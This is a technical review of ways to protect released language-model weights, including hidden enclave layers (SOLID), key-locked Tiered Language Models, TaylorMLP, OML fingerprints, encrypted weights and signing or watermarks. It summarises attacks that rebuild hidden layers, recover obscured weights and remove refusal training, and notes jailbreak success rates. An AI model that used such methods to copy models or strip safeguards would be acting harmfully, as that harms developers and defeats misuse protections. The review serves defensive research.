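The performance loss measured on the H100 differs between *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which suggests that it depends heavily on the set-up. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found the same within a single machine, where ordinary software with avoidable settings lost 30 to 40 percent. Their best figures warrant some caution because they work for a company called Confidential.ai, but even a 20 percent loss is far from prohibitive.

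Protection left the newer B200's usable 183 GB of memory intact, yet *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still calls it impractical to run an entire leading model inside an enclave, because of limits on memory and speed. *SecureInfer* (2025), which divides LLaMA-2 between protected and ordinary hardware, ran into such memory limits. Customers may therefore have to split the model on older machines, but probably not on new ones.

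*CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip may still recover weights from its memory, even with the protection switched on. That person could be an intruder or a dishonest employee in a data centre, or the customer if the chip is on the customer's premises. Asad and Grunseid don't address this risk because they measured speed and assumed the security guarantee held.

### The threat that SOLID addresses

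Huang and colleagues presented their design, SOLID, in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It hides the bottom layers, which process the text first, and leaves the rest open to the customer.

The attacker in this scenario wants a copy of the model that works without the enclosure. They know the architecture of every layer, have all the open weights, and can query the system freely and see both its final answers and the outputs of the withheld layers. They then train replacement layers to imitate the withheld ones, distilling only the missing part of the model. The scenario assumes that nobody can read the enclosure's memory.

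To score a defence, the researchers divide the copy's test score by the original's:

$$R(I) = \frac{\text{average score of the copy when the layers in } I \text{ are hidden}}{\text{average score of the original}}$$

A ratio of 100 percent means the copy does as well as the original. SOLID searches for the smallest set of layers to hide that keeps the ratio about as low as hiding the entire model would.

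### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues' case for hiding the bottom layers is that a deep model has a transition layer, and that hiding layers before it protects the model more than hiding the same number after it. They support this with a theorem about a simplified model that has infinitely many layers and a limit on the size of its weights. Each layer contains only attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. The attacker has the exact weights of every layer except one, which is a fraction *α* of the way up. To represent the result of the attacker's training, the theorem draws the replacement layer's weights from a continuous random distribution.

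The proof separates the numbers inside the model into a part that all tokens share and a part in which they differ. In each layer the shared part doubles, while the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + *β*, where *β* is below 1 and depends on the limit on the weights. After enough layers the shared part swamps the differences, and the copy ends up with the same numbers for every token, which makes it useless. According to the theorem, this is almost certain to happen when the hidden layer lies below

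$$\alpha^* = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}.$$

With *β* = 0.5, for example, *α\** is about 0.42, so the hidden layer would have to be in the bottom 42 percent. Above that point, the theorem shows only that some model exists for which a copy avoids the collapse on some input.

This argument has a serious problem. The step that doubles the shared part applies to every layer, whatever its weights. If the step holds, the original model's outputs also collapse on almost any input, and the position of the hidden layer makes no difference. But the original model works, so the argument can't explain why the copy fails. The step also treats attention as symmetric between tokens, which it generally isn't, and the theorem leaves out further processing that real layers do. The case for hiding the bottom layers therefore rests on the experiments.

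### Choosing how many layers to hide

The direct way to choose would be to attack the model once for each possible number of hidden layers, which is expensive. SOLID uses a shortcut that its designers call distillation difficulty:

$$DD(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss of the model with random weights in the layers } I\right]$$

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and the researchers compute it before any attacker does any training. They randomize the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and stop when the loss reaches 95 percent of a fully random model's loss. They use 1,500 examples and average over three sets of random weights.

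For Llama 2 7B, a fully random model has a loss of 11.19, so the threshold is 10.63. Randomizing just the first layer gives a loss of 11.11, which is above the threshold, so SOLID stops there, with one of the 32 layers hidden. Randomizing the second-to-last layer gives a loss of only 3.06.

The shortcut predicted the results of the actual attacks well on four models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98. It failed on OPT-350M, a much smaller model, where the correlation was about −0.33 and hiding the middle layers gave the best protection.

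My main doubt about such a measure is that it shows how broken the model is before repair rather than how hard it is to repair.

Huang and colleagues answer that training moves the weights of a very large network only slightly, by an amount on the order of the number of attack examples divided by the square root of the number of weights. Their standard attack used 51,000 examples, and the square root of 7 billion weights is about 84,000, so for a model of that size the ratio is about 0.6. That isn't obviously negligible, and it grows as an attacker adds examples.

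### How well the copies worked

The tests covered five models: Llama 2 with 70 and 7 billion weights, Mistral 7B, Phi-2 with 2.7 billion and Phi-1.5 with 1.3 billion. All date from 2023. The researchers attacked each one and gave the copies 16 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, programming and mathematics. These are the copies' average scores as a percentage of the original's:

| Model | Bottom hidden | Top hidden | Everything hidden |
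|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (two of 80 layers) | 21.7 | 74.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 2 7B (one of 32) | 25.3 | 86.5 | 25.9 |
| Mistral 7B (one of 32) | 22.5 | 73.7 | 22.8 |
| Phi-2 (two at the bottom or one at the top, of 32) | 23.9 | 88.9 | 22.4 |

Hiding the top layer, as some earlier designs did, does not prevent attackers from copying the model. When the top layer of Llama 2 7B was hidden, using ten times as many attack examples raised the copy's performance from 86.5 to 96.9 percent of the original's. With the bottom layer hidden, the same increase raised it only from 25.3 to 25.8 percent. Copies of Phi-1.5 were also about as poor with its bottom layers hidden as with the whole model hidden.

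Hiding 2.5 percent of the weights was enough to make this attack fail completely. The ratio of 22 percent is roughly what guessing would produce, so it does not mean that the attacker recovered a fifth of the model. The copy of Llama 2 70B scored 50.5 percent on a test with two choices per question and 23.2 percent on one with four. It scored almost zero in mathematics and zero in programming.

In the comparison where everything was hidden, the attacker had to train all 70 billion weights from random values on 51,000 examples, which was very unlikely to work. A real competitor would more likely start from another open-weight model and could end up well above chance. So the tests show that SOLID matches a closed model's resistance to a very weak attack, but not to a capable one.

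The copy's score rose steadily as the researchers moved the single hidden layer deeper into Llama 2 7B. The copy scored 31 percent with the first layer hidden, 37 with layer 16, 51 with layer 20, 69 with layer 24 and 86 with layer 30. These scores use a slightly different average, on which hiding everything gives 31 percent. In Mistral 7B, the rise began only around layer 24. In the two Phi models, only hiding the very first pair of layers gave good protection. A developer would have to experiment on each new model to find which layers to hide.

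### What hiding layers costs the customer

The researchers then fine-tuned the open layers of each model for particular kinds of work. For Llama 2 70B they used a 4-bit copy with adapters, the QLoRA method. The scores were:

| Task | Everything hidden | Two bottom layers hidden | Two top layers hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.2 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Programming | 24.9 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 44.6 |
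| Medicine | 53.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Law | 79.6 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.2 |

Hiding the two bottom layers lowered scores by less than two points on each of these tasks, and hiding the two top layers lowered them by at most 2.2. Across all the models, the largest loss with bottom layers hidden was about three points, for Mistral 7B in law. But hiding five layers of Llama 2 7B instead of one lowered its mathematics score after fine-tuning from 29 to 21 percent, compared with 20 percent before any fine-tuning.

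Hiding the bottom layers has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the theorem. Training works backwards from the answer and can stop at the lowest layer the user wants to change, so it never has to enter hidden layers at the bottom. If the top layers are hidden, corrections have to pass through them before reaching the user's layers. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the computer with the upper layers sends back a gradient (the direction in which each number should change) to train the user's layers.

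The mathematics and programming scores in the "everything hidden" column are those of the original model, because the comparison allowed no fine-tuning when everything was hidden. But a developer could let customers fine-tune inside the enclosure. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10 to 13 percent for training in protected mode on eight B200 chips. On such hardware, SOLID's remaining advantage is that customers can inspect most of the layers and train them by any method they like, without asking the developer to support it.

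### Protecting ownership and preventing misuse

These experiments all concern copying. *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, a 2025 workshop version of the SOLID paper, also argues that installing closed models on a customer's premises "mitigates misuse risks", but the experiments give that claim little support.

A customer can misuse the system without copying it. The enclosure computes the withheld layers for any request, harmful or not, and the customer can retrain the other 97 percent of the weights. One of the six customization tasks was preference training, which developers also use to teach models to refuse, and it worked about equally well whether or not layers were withheld. Nobody in the study tried to train refusals away, but the same access would allow it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*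 that such tampering may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models built to resist thousands of steps of it.

A small test by Huang and colleagues points the same way. Prompts written to trick the semi-open Llama 2 7B into harmful answers succeeded 26.5 percent of the time, and a defence designed to stop such prompts cut this to zero. The researchers list these attacks among the things SOLID doesn't address.

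Withholding layers can still limit how far a model spreads. Stolen or leaked open layers don't run without the withheld ones, and the developer can choose which customers receive an enclosure. This doesn't restrict what those customers do with the model.

A developer's control over what customers do with the model depends on where the hidden layers run. If they run on the developer's server, the developer can look for signs of misuse and cut off an account. Casper and colleagues see split inference mainly as a stage in which a developer watches how people use a model before deciding whether to publish all of it. If the hidden layers run in a sealed box at a hospital, the developer can't see how the model is used, which is what the hospital wanted. The developer could design the box to stop working without periodic renewal, but someone would still have to discover misuse before the developer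 would know to cut off access.

### How recovery cost grows

A developer who mainly fears copying needs to know how much it would cost a determined attacker to rebuild the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues call this cost poorly understood. They write that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but that nobody has established how the cost changes with model size, the share hidden, the architecture and the attack method.

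In the SOLID tests, hiding about 100 million weights was enough to stop the attack on Mistral 7B, while Llama 2 7B needed about 200 million hidden, so the number needed doesn't depend on model size alone. Phi-1.5 needed 7 percent of its weights hidden, compared with 3 percent for Llama 2 7B. The share also depended on the ability being protected. In Llama 2 7B, hiding 1 percent was enough to keep the copy from doing mathematics, but blocking common-sense reasoning took 3 percent.

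The share of layers withheld also mattered in a later study of small image-recognition networks, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026). The attacker already had some of the lower layers, and the more layers the attacker had, the less training data the attacker needed to build a model within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. This fits the finding that hidden top layers are easy to replace, but the study didn't test the more interesting case, in which the lower layers are withheld.

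Other researchers have given up on hiding whole layers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* calls that strategy flawed because its protection is incomplete, and describes a shift towards designs that disguise the data sent to ordinary chips. *SLIP* (2024) and its successor *SLIP-SEC* (2025) divide a model's weights between a trusted computer and an untrusted one that does most of the computation. *SLIP*'s security proof assumes that the division is "safe", meaning roughly that the untrusted side can't build a good copy from its share and its queries, so a developer would still need to find out whether that is true.

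None of these studies repeats the SOLID attack on a recent language model, so the amount of training an attacker would need is known only within loose bounds. With the methods tried, rebuilding the hidden first layer of Llama 2 7B takes more than 500,000 examples. At up to 512 tokens each, 500,000 examples hold at most 256 million tokens, a tiny amount next to what developers use for pre-training. For the 70-billion-weight model, the largest attack reported used only 51,000 examples. Rebuilding a few layers shouldn't take more training than building the entire model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. The true amount could lie almost anywhere between these bounds, and a developer who publishes the open layers can't take them back if it turns out to be low.

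## Experiments that publish complete weights in a locked or altered form

A model with missing layers needs someone else's server, or a sealed enclosure, to generate every token. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by releasing all the weights in an altered form that limits what users can do with them, either by requiring a key or permission or by making the model deliberately slow.

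### How a rearrangement can hide an ability

El Feghali and colleagues call their design Tiered Language Models. The key is a list of swaps, each between two units in different layers. Most swaps exchange two neurons, small units that each combine many inputs into one number, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. A few exchange two attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Swapping two neurons within one layer wouldn't change the model's output, because the model adds the neurons' results together and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

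If a model has *N* units and the key swaps *k* pairs of them, the number of possible keys is

$$M = \frac{N!}{(N-2k)!\;2^k\;k!}.$$

With six units, there are 45 possible keys that each swap two separate pairs. The smaller of the two models in the study has 180 million weights, and its key contains 878 neuron swaps and two attention-head swaps, which together move about 5 percent of the weights. Even the most compact encoding of such a key takes about 48,000 bits, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 48,000 possible keys, too many to guess blindly. The key file would still be small for a model with 100 billion weights, at about 266 KB, compared with 1.9 GB for an adapter one percent the size of the model.

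A developer can't add this lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7 to 50.8 percent. The model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start of pre-training. Each full training step goes like this:

1. The model predicts a batch of public text in its published arrangement, and the training algorithm works out how each weight should change to improve the predictions.
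2. The program applies the swaps, and the algorithm does the same for the keyed arrangement.
3. The swappable weights change only as the keyed arrangement requires. The other 95 percent follow the average of the two.

If *g* stands for the change that each arrangement calls for, the rule is

$$\text{swappable weights: } g_{\text{key}}, \qquad \text{all others: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{\text{public}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{\text{key}}.$$

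The published arrangement uses the swappable weights but does not influence how they change, so it learns to rely mainly on the other weights. This limits the damage when the swappable weights change again later.

The hidden ability goes in after pre-training. The developer freezes the other 95 percent of the weights, applies the key, and trains only the swappable weights on private data. The training mainly minimizes

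$$L = L_{\text{private}} + \beta\, D_{\text{public}},$$

where the first term measures errors on the private data and *D* measures how far the published arrangement's predictions on public text have moved from where they were. El Feghali and colleagues set *β* to 0.1. A larger value keeps the public model steadier but lets the keyed one learn less.

### What the two models learned

The researchers trained the 180-million-weight model on 18 billion tokens of English web text and a 650-million-weight model on 65 billion. They then trained the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish with the key applied. The keyed arrangement got steadily better at predicting Spanish, while the published one neither improved at Spanish nor got worse at English.

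They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. With a language model as judge, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50 percent to more than 85 percent, and the public one's fell to about 15 percent. The two final rates add up to about 100 percent, so the judge may have been comparing the two arrangements with each other. If so, the fall doesn't mean that the public model got worse.

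The cleanest test used biographies of 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. Each biography was written with these four facts in all 24 possible orders. After about 25 passes through this text, the smaller model could complete all 400 biographies with the key and none without it.

Running both arrangements at every step doubles the computing needed for pre-training. On the smaller model, running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps cut the extra computing to about 5 percent and worked nearly as well. But the tiered model needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary one to predict public text equally well. If the two increases multiply, pre-training takes about 11 percent more computing, which would add tens of millions of dollars for a system that costs hundreds of millions to build.

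### Attacks without the full key

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all on the model that had memorized the biographies.

In one test, the attacker has 200 of the biographies, half the total, and fine-tunes the public arrangement on them to try to recover the rest. The test compared the locked model with an ordinary model and with a tiered model that had never seen the biographies. All three learned the 200 biographies at about the same rate, and none recalled any of the others, even after 100 passes.

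Another test assumed that the attacker knows part of the key. The researchers applied random portions of the key, 100 times for each size. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90 percent of the key had been applied, then rose steeply.

The remaining attack looked for traces of the lock in the weights. Private training tends to leave swappable neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. A simple program, told how many units to pick, chose the right ones about 54 percent of the time. This doesn't reveal which unit swaps with which, but it shrinks the search. El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the swaps among the attacks they haven't tried. The huge number of possible keys protects against guessing the whole key at once, but protects much less if an attacker can check parts of a guess separately. Recall of the biographies gives almost no such feedback below 90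 percent, though some other measurement might.

The researchers acknowledge that their models are tiny by current standards, that they tried only three attacks, and that they offer no proof of security. They also couldn't test a dangerous ability, because models this small don't have any.

### Hidden facts and skills that can be trained again

The fine-tuning test shows that the attacker didn't extract hidden facts, but it doesn't rule out an outsider training the same ability into the model again. An invented salary is easy to keep secret because no public source contains it and it can't be inferred from another person's salary. Spanish is harder to withhold because Spanish text is widely available, and the public arrangement is an ordinary open-weight model that anyone with enough of that text can fine-tune. In the test itself, the locked model learned the supplied biographies as readily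 as the ordinary one did, so the lock didn't hinder someone who had the data.

This matters for the virology example that El Feghali and colleagues use to motivate the design. The lock could keep the advanced ability from outsiders if that ability comes from unpublished laboratory results, but if it comes from papers and textbooks that anyone can collect, an attacker only has to pay for the data and the training.

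El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A few demonstrations were enough to recover those models' locked abilities. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a few demonstrations of a skill can bring out the rest of that skill, whereas 200 invented biographies contain no information about the other 200. A better test would hide a skill and then measure whether the public arrangement learns it from less data than a model that never had it. Without that test, it's unclear whether the lock holds for skills as well as it does for facts.

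The lock also doesn't limit what people with the key can do. An authorized user can apply the swaps once, which takes a few hundredths of a second even for a 30-billion-weight model, and save the unlocked model as an ordinary file. One leaked copy of the key would unlock every copy of the model already downloaded, and the developer couldn't change the lock on those copies.

### TaylorMLP, an altered form that didn't last

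An earlier design gave everyone the full ability but tried to hide some of the exact weights and make the model slow. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, called it TaylorMLP. In part of each layer, a model passes numbers through a fixed curve and multiplies the results by a table of weights. TaylorMLP replaces the curve and the table with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a curve near a chosen point. For a single number *z* and a chosen point *z₀*, the published form is

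$$y \approx \theta_0 + \theta_1 (z - z_0) + \theta_2 (z - z_0)^2 + \dots + \theta_N (z - z_0)^N.$$

The user gets the *θ* values instead of the original weights. More terms give a closer match but take longer to compute. For Llama 3 8B, where the method hid about 1.3 billion weights, the results were:

| Version | Seconds per token | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | 44.0 |
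| Powers up to 0 | 0.036 | 20.7 |
| Powers up to 2 | 0.068 | 43.4 |
| Powers up to 4 | 0.134 | 44.0 |
| Powers up to 8 | 0.324 | 44.1 |

Wang and colleagues treat four powers as the point where this model regains its original accuracy, at 4.3 times the original delay. Mistral 7B and Phi-2 needed eight powers, which multiplied their delays by 8.7 and 3.9. The idea was that people could try the model on private data and then ask for the real weights if they wanted to use it at scale. The delay might deter a company with millions of customers, but someone with one harmful question could wait a few minutes for the answer.

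The researchers also argued that the design blocks fine-tuning with adapters, because users don't have the original weights. But their experiments tested a different attack, rebuilding the hidden weights by training. They set those weights to random values and trained the model on the data from the four tests. Mistral's average score was 7.8 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for the original. Guessing would score around 20 percent on these multiple-choice tests, so the training seems to have gone wrong, and the result is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to rebuild. An attempt to rebuild Llama 3's hidden weights by distillation also failed badly.

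Within a year, *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presented a better attack, which recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the hidden weights in six models, each weight to within one percent of its true value. Attacking the largest model, Llama 2 13B, took under ten minutes and cost 22 cents. A user who recovers the weights can run the model at its original speed and fine-tune it as usual.

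Yang and colleagues also say what a secure scheme of this kind would have to prevent. The minimum requirement is that nobody can recover the original weights. A stronger one is that nobody can get the same answers with less computation than the published form needs, which even quantizing the published file to speed it up could violate. TaylorMLP did not meet the minimum requirement. This is a reason to be cautious about Tiered Language Models too, because when each scheme was published, the evidence for its security was that its designers' own attacks had failed.

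### Asking permission for every request

With a Tiered Language Model, anyone who has the key can use the hidden ability without limit. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose finer control, in which each request needs its own permission. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal. In the ideal version:

1. The user's computer turns a request into a short code and sends the code to the model's owner.
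2. If the owner approves, it returns a permission that works only for that request.
3. The user runs the model locally on the request and the permission together. Without a valid permission, the answers are poor.

The request can stay on the user's machine, which suits a hospital. But if the code hides the request's text, the owner can count and charge for requests but can't tell which ones are harmful. Safety rules that depend on what the user asks would need some other check.

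The difficulty is tying the permission to the model. If the file contains a separate step that checks permissions, its holder can find that step and delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check so entangled with the model's calculation that removing it would ruin the model. They also prove that no design can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing and unlimited authorized answers, because such an attacker can learn to imitate the model from its answers alone. The number of answers that is enough has the form

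$$N = C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *d* measures how complex the model is, *ε* is the error that the attacker will accept, *δ* is the chance of failure and *C* is a constant. An attacker who wants half the error needs about four times as many answers. The owner has to keep every buyer, and every group of buyers who pool their answers, below the limit. The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody has worked out the constant for a real language model.

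Nobody has built the ideal version for a large model. Cheng and colleagues consider scrambling the software, which costs almost nothing to run but which they expect determined attackers to break. They also consider protected hardware and encryption. What they actually built, OML 1.0, drops the permission check and tries to catch cheating afterwards. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model. Companies that host it sign a licence, put down a deposit and report each use, and inspectors send the secret questions to public services. If a host leaves a share *α* of its requests unreported, the chance of catching it with *n* questions is

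$$P = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^n.$$

Asking 50 questions would give a 99.5 percent chance of catching a host that hides 10 percent of its traffic, provided the planted pairs survive later changes to the model.

Cheng (2025), in a talk also titled *OML*, says that this version can't detect private use and that the owner can't take the model back from someone who has it. Cheng also warns that catching violations only afterwards may increase safety risks. In effect, OML 1.0 is an ordinary open-weight release with a planted mark and a contract. The project began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency, which may explain why OML is better suited to collecting payment than to preventing harm.

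### Encrypted files and approved hardware

A developer can also publish weights that nobody can read without a key. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for this, based on one that many open-weight models already use. A program encrypts each table of weights with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The names and sizes of the tables stay readable so that existing software can locate them in the file, and a digital signature reveals any tampering with this readable part. The file also contains the developer's conditions for access. When a user loads the model, the software checks these conditions and requests the key from a key service.

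Anyone can host an encrypted weight file on a public site without giving the model away, because the file is useless without the key. The public gets much less from it than from a Tiered Language Model, which anyone can use as an ordinary model. But the format also lets a developer encrypt only some of the tables, which gives much the same result as withholding a few layers, except that the locked parts are included in the same file.

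Encryption by itself doesn't stop an authorized customer from copying the model. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to work with ordinary software, so the decrypted weights end up in memory on the customer's machine. Their threat model covers only attackers who lack the key.

To keep the weights from the customer as well, the key service has to release the key only to approved hardware. In Cheng and colleagues' version, a trusted execution environment holds the whole model instead of a few layers. If the hardware's signed report matches the approved program, the service sends the key straight to that environment, which decrypts the weights, runs the model, and shows the customer only the answers.

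Cheng and colleagues ruled this out for large models because graphics chips with such protection weren't yet on sale. They are now, and the slowdowns measured on them are modest enough to make the approach practical. This is the only design here that gives the developer a workable way to cut off a customer, by refusing to renew the key. The customer can't inspect the weights and can fine-tune them only if the approved program allows it. The developer also has to trust the chip maker, and the protection may not hold against a customer who takes the machine apart.

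### Calculating on weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust a chip because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone who has encrypted versions of 2 and 3 can produce an encrypted 5 without learning any of the three numbers, and only the holder of the secret key can read the result.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use computation on encrypted data with a language model: encrypting the weights, which protects the developer, or encrypting the request, which protects the user. To lock a downloadable model, the developer would encrypt the weights. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the user runs the whole computation locally and then sends the encrypted answer to the developer, who decrypts it if the user has permission. The developer therefore controls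 access to every answer but can also read it, so the user loses the privacy that was the main reason to run the model locally.

Speed has long been the other obstacle. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, and Zhu and colleagues (December 2025) noted that even a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes for one pass. Progress since then has been quick. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) generated text with Llama 3 8B at just under 100 seconds per token. Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), ran a 128-token input through all 32 layers of the same model in 366 seconds on one H100 chip, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method.

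Homomorphic encryption now works on models with billions of weights, but at 100 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take about 28 hours. Both systems also encrypt the user's request but leave the weights readable on the server. They could let a hospital use a developer's model without revealing patient data, but they don't lock a model that the hospital has downloaded. Encrypting the weights as well would be even slower, because nearly every multiplication would then involve two encrypted numbers.

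### The designs against the four questions

| Design | Can the holder run it? | Can the holder change it? | Can the holder recover what the developer withheld? | Can anyone trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Models | Yes, with the public abilities | Yes | Hidden facts: not in three tests on a small model. Skills: probably, with the right training data | Not tested |
| TaylorMLP | Yes, about 4 to 9 times slower | Yes, after recovering the weights | Yes, for less than a dollar | Only with a separate watermark |
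| OML 1.0 | Yes, with full ability | Yes | The developer withholds only the secret pairs | Yes, while the planted pairs survive |
| Encrypted weights, key released only to approved hardware | Only on that hardware, while the developer allows it | Only as the approved program allows | Only by defeating the hardware or distilling the answers | The signature identifies the encrypted file but not a leaked, decrypted copy |
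| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Far too slowly for normal use, and the developer must decrypt each answer | Not in practice | Only by distilling the answers | Every working copy still needs the developer's key |

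## File signatures and planted marks after a model is modified

People who download a model often quantize it, fine-tune it or merge it with another before republishing it. After any of these changes, the developer's file signature no longer matches. A planted mark, also called a watermark or fingerprint, can survive them because it doesn't depend on any single byte.

### Signing a file

Signing and checking a model takes three steps:

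1. The developer's program computes a hash of the model's files. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, that always comes out the same for the same bytes and completely different if even one bit changes.
2. The program signs the hash with a private key that only the developer has.
3. A user's program computes the hash of the downloaded files and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key.

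A signature match means the user has exactly the files the key's owner signed, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives as the purpose of signing. It doesn't mean the model is safe. Comparing the hashes of a model and its quantized copy doesn't reveal that the two are related. An adapter is easier to handle because it is a separate file, so publishing one beside an unchanged base model leaves the base model's signature valid. Merging the adapter into the weights makes that signature invalid.

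The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its software in April 2025. Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. According to OpenSSF, the software handles models of any format and size. Developers can sign with an ordinary key pair, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. With Sigstore, the user states whose signature to expect and the program checks for that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

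Support from the sites that host models matters because few users will run such checks themselves. In 2023, Google wanted these sites to put a badge on every signed model. HiddenLayer cites NVIDIA's NGC catalog as a site that is adopting the standard, but NVIDIA helped write the standard, so this is weak evidence of wide uptake.

### A chain of signed records

Each person who changes a model can sign a record of the change. Suppose a developer signs a 140 GB file. A distributor rounds the weights, which shrinks the file to 39 GB, and signs a record of both files' hashes and the settings used. A hospital fine-tunes the smaller file and signs a similar record. Anyone who receives the hospital's model can then follow the records back to the developer, checking one signature at each step.

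Google pointed to SLSA, an existing specification for records of how software was built. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) outlines steps towards tamper-proof records for models.

The signature on a record proves who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. Anyone with the original weights can check a claim about rounding by repeating it with the same program and settings and comparing the hashes. Outsiders can't do this if the developer has published only the rounded copy. Fine-tuning is hard to repeat exactly even with all the data, so outsiders usually have to trust the signer's claim about it.

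The chain also works only if everyone in it is willing to be traced. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm. Someone who turns a model into a tool for fraud can leave out the record or sign the file as original work. To trace that copy, the developer needs an identifying mark inside the model itself.

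### Where an owner can plant a mark

An owner can add a secret pattern to the weights themselves. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) credits Uchida and colleagues with the first such mark, in 2017, and notes that overwriting could defeat it. The owner needs the suspect's weight file to check for this mark, which is a problem if the suspect offers the model only as an online service.

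A planted response can be detected through such a service. The owner trains the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, and later sends that prompt to the suspect model. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight prompts made of random characters, all with the same random reply. Scalable Fingerprinting uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. OML 1.0 also relies on planted responses.

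The owner can also bias the model's choice of words, then test a document for that bias without access to the model that wrote it. Before each new token, the best-known scheme uses a secret key and the preceding text to label part of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as "green", and the model favours green tokens. If a quarter is green, a 200-token text from any other source should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about six. A text with 80 would be nearly five standard deviations above the expected count.

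A closed service can apply this rule while it generates text. The user of a downloaded model controls that step and can skip the rule, so the owner has to build the bias into the weights. Owners usually do this by distillation, training the model to imitate a version of itself that follows the rule.

### A mark that survives rounding

A small calculation shows how a mark can survive even when rounding erases it from most of the weights. Take weights with a standard deviation of 0.3, and add a secret pattern that raises or lowers each one by 0.01. Then round everything in steps of 0.10. To look for the mark, the owner multiplies each rounded weight by its sign in the pattern and takes the average:

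$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\hat{w}_i, \qquad m_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

In an unmarked model, the pluses and minuses have nothing to do with the weights, so *T* is close to zero. In the marked model, *T* is close to 0.01. The typical error in *T* comes from the spread of the weights and, to a much smaller extent, from rounding:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2/12}}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

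With a million weights, the standard error is 0.0003, so the mark is about 33 standard errors above chance, compared with about 3.3 for ten thousand weights.

Rounding erases the mark from about nine weights in ten. A weight of 0.12 that the pattern raises to 0.13 still rounds to 0.10. But a weight of 0.145 becomes 0.155 and rounds to 0.20 instead of 0.10. About one weight in ten moves by ten times the intended amount, so the average shift is still 0.01. Unlearning survives rounding much less well because its typical changes are less than a thousandth of a step. A mark that small, 0.0001 here, would be only a third of a standard error above chance in a million weights.

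The calculation assumes that the weights are spread evenly within each step, that the integers cover the whole range of weights, and that the rounding errors are unrelated to the secret pattern. It also assumes that the owner knows which weight is which.

An owner who checks more models needs a score further above chance. A score of 3.3 standard errors above chance comes up by accident about once in 2,200 tries. If the owner tested all 177,691 models that Levine and colleagues counted in llama.cpp's format, about 80 unrelated ones would reach that score. At 33 standard errors, false alarms from chance are not a practical concern.

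By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning that moves each weight by about 0.01 in directions unrelated to the pattern hardly changes the score. Averaging the marked model with its unmarked original halves the mark, which leaves a score of about 17. So a mark that the owner can read directly from the weights should survive ordinary use well, at least in this simplified setting.

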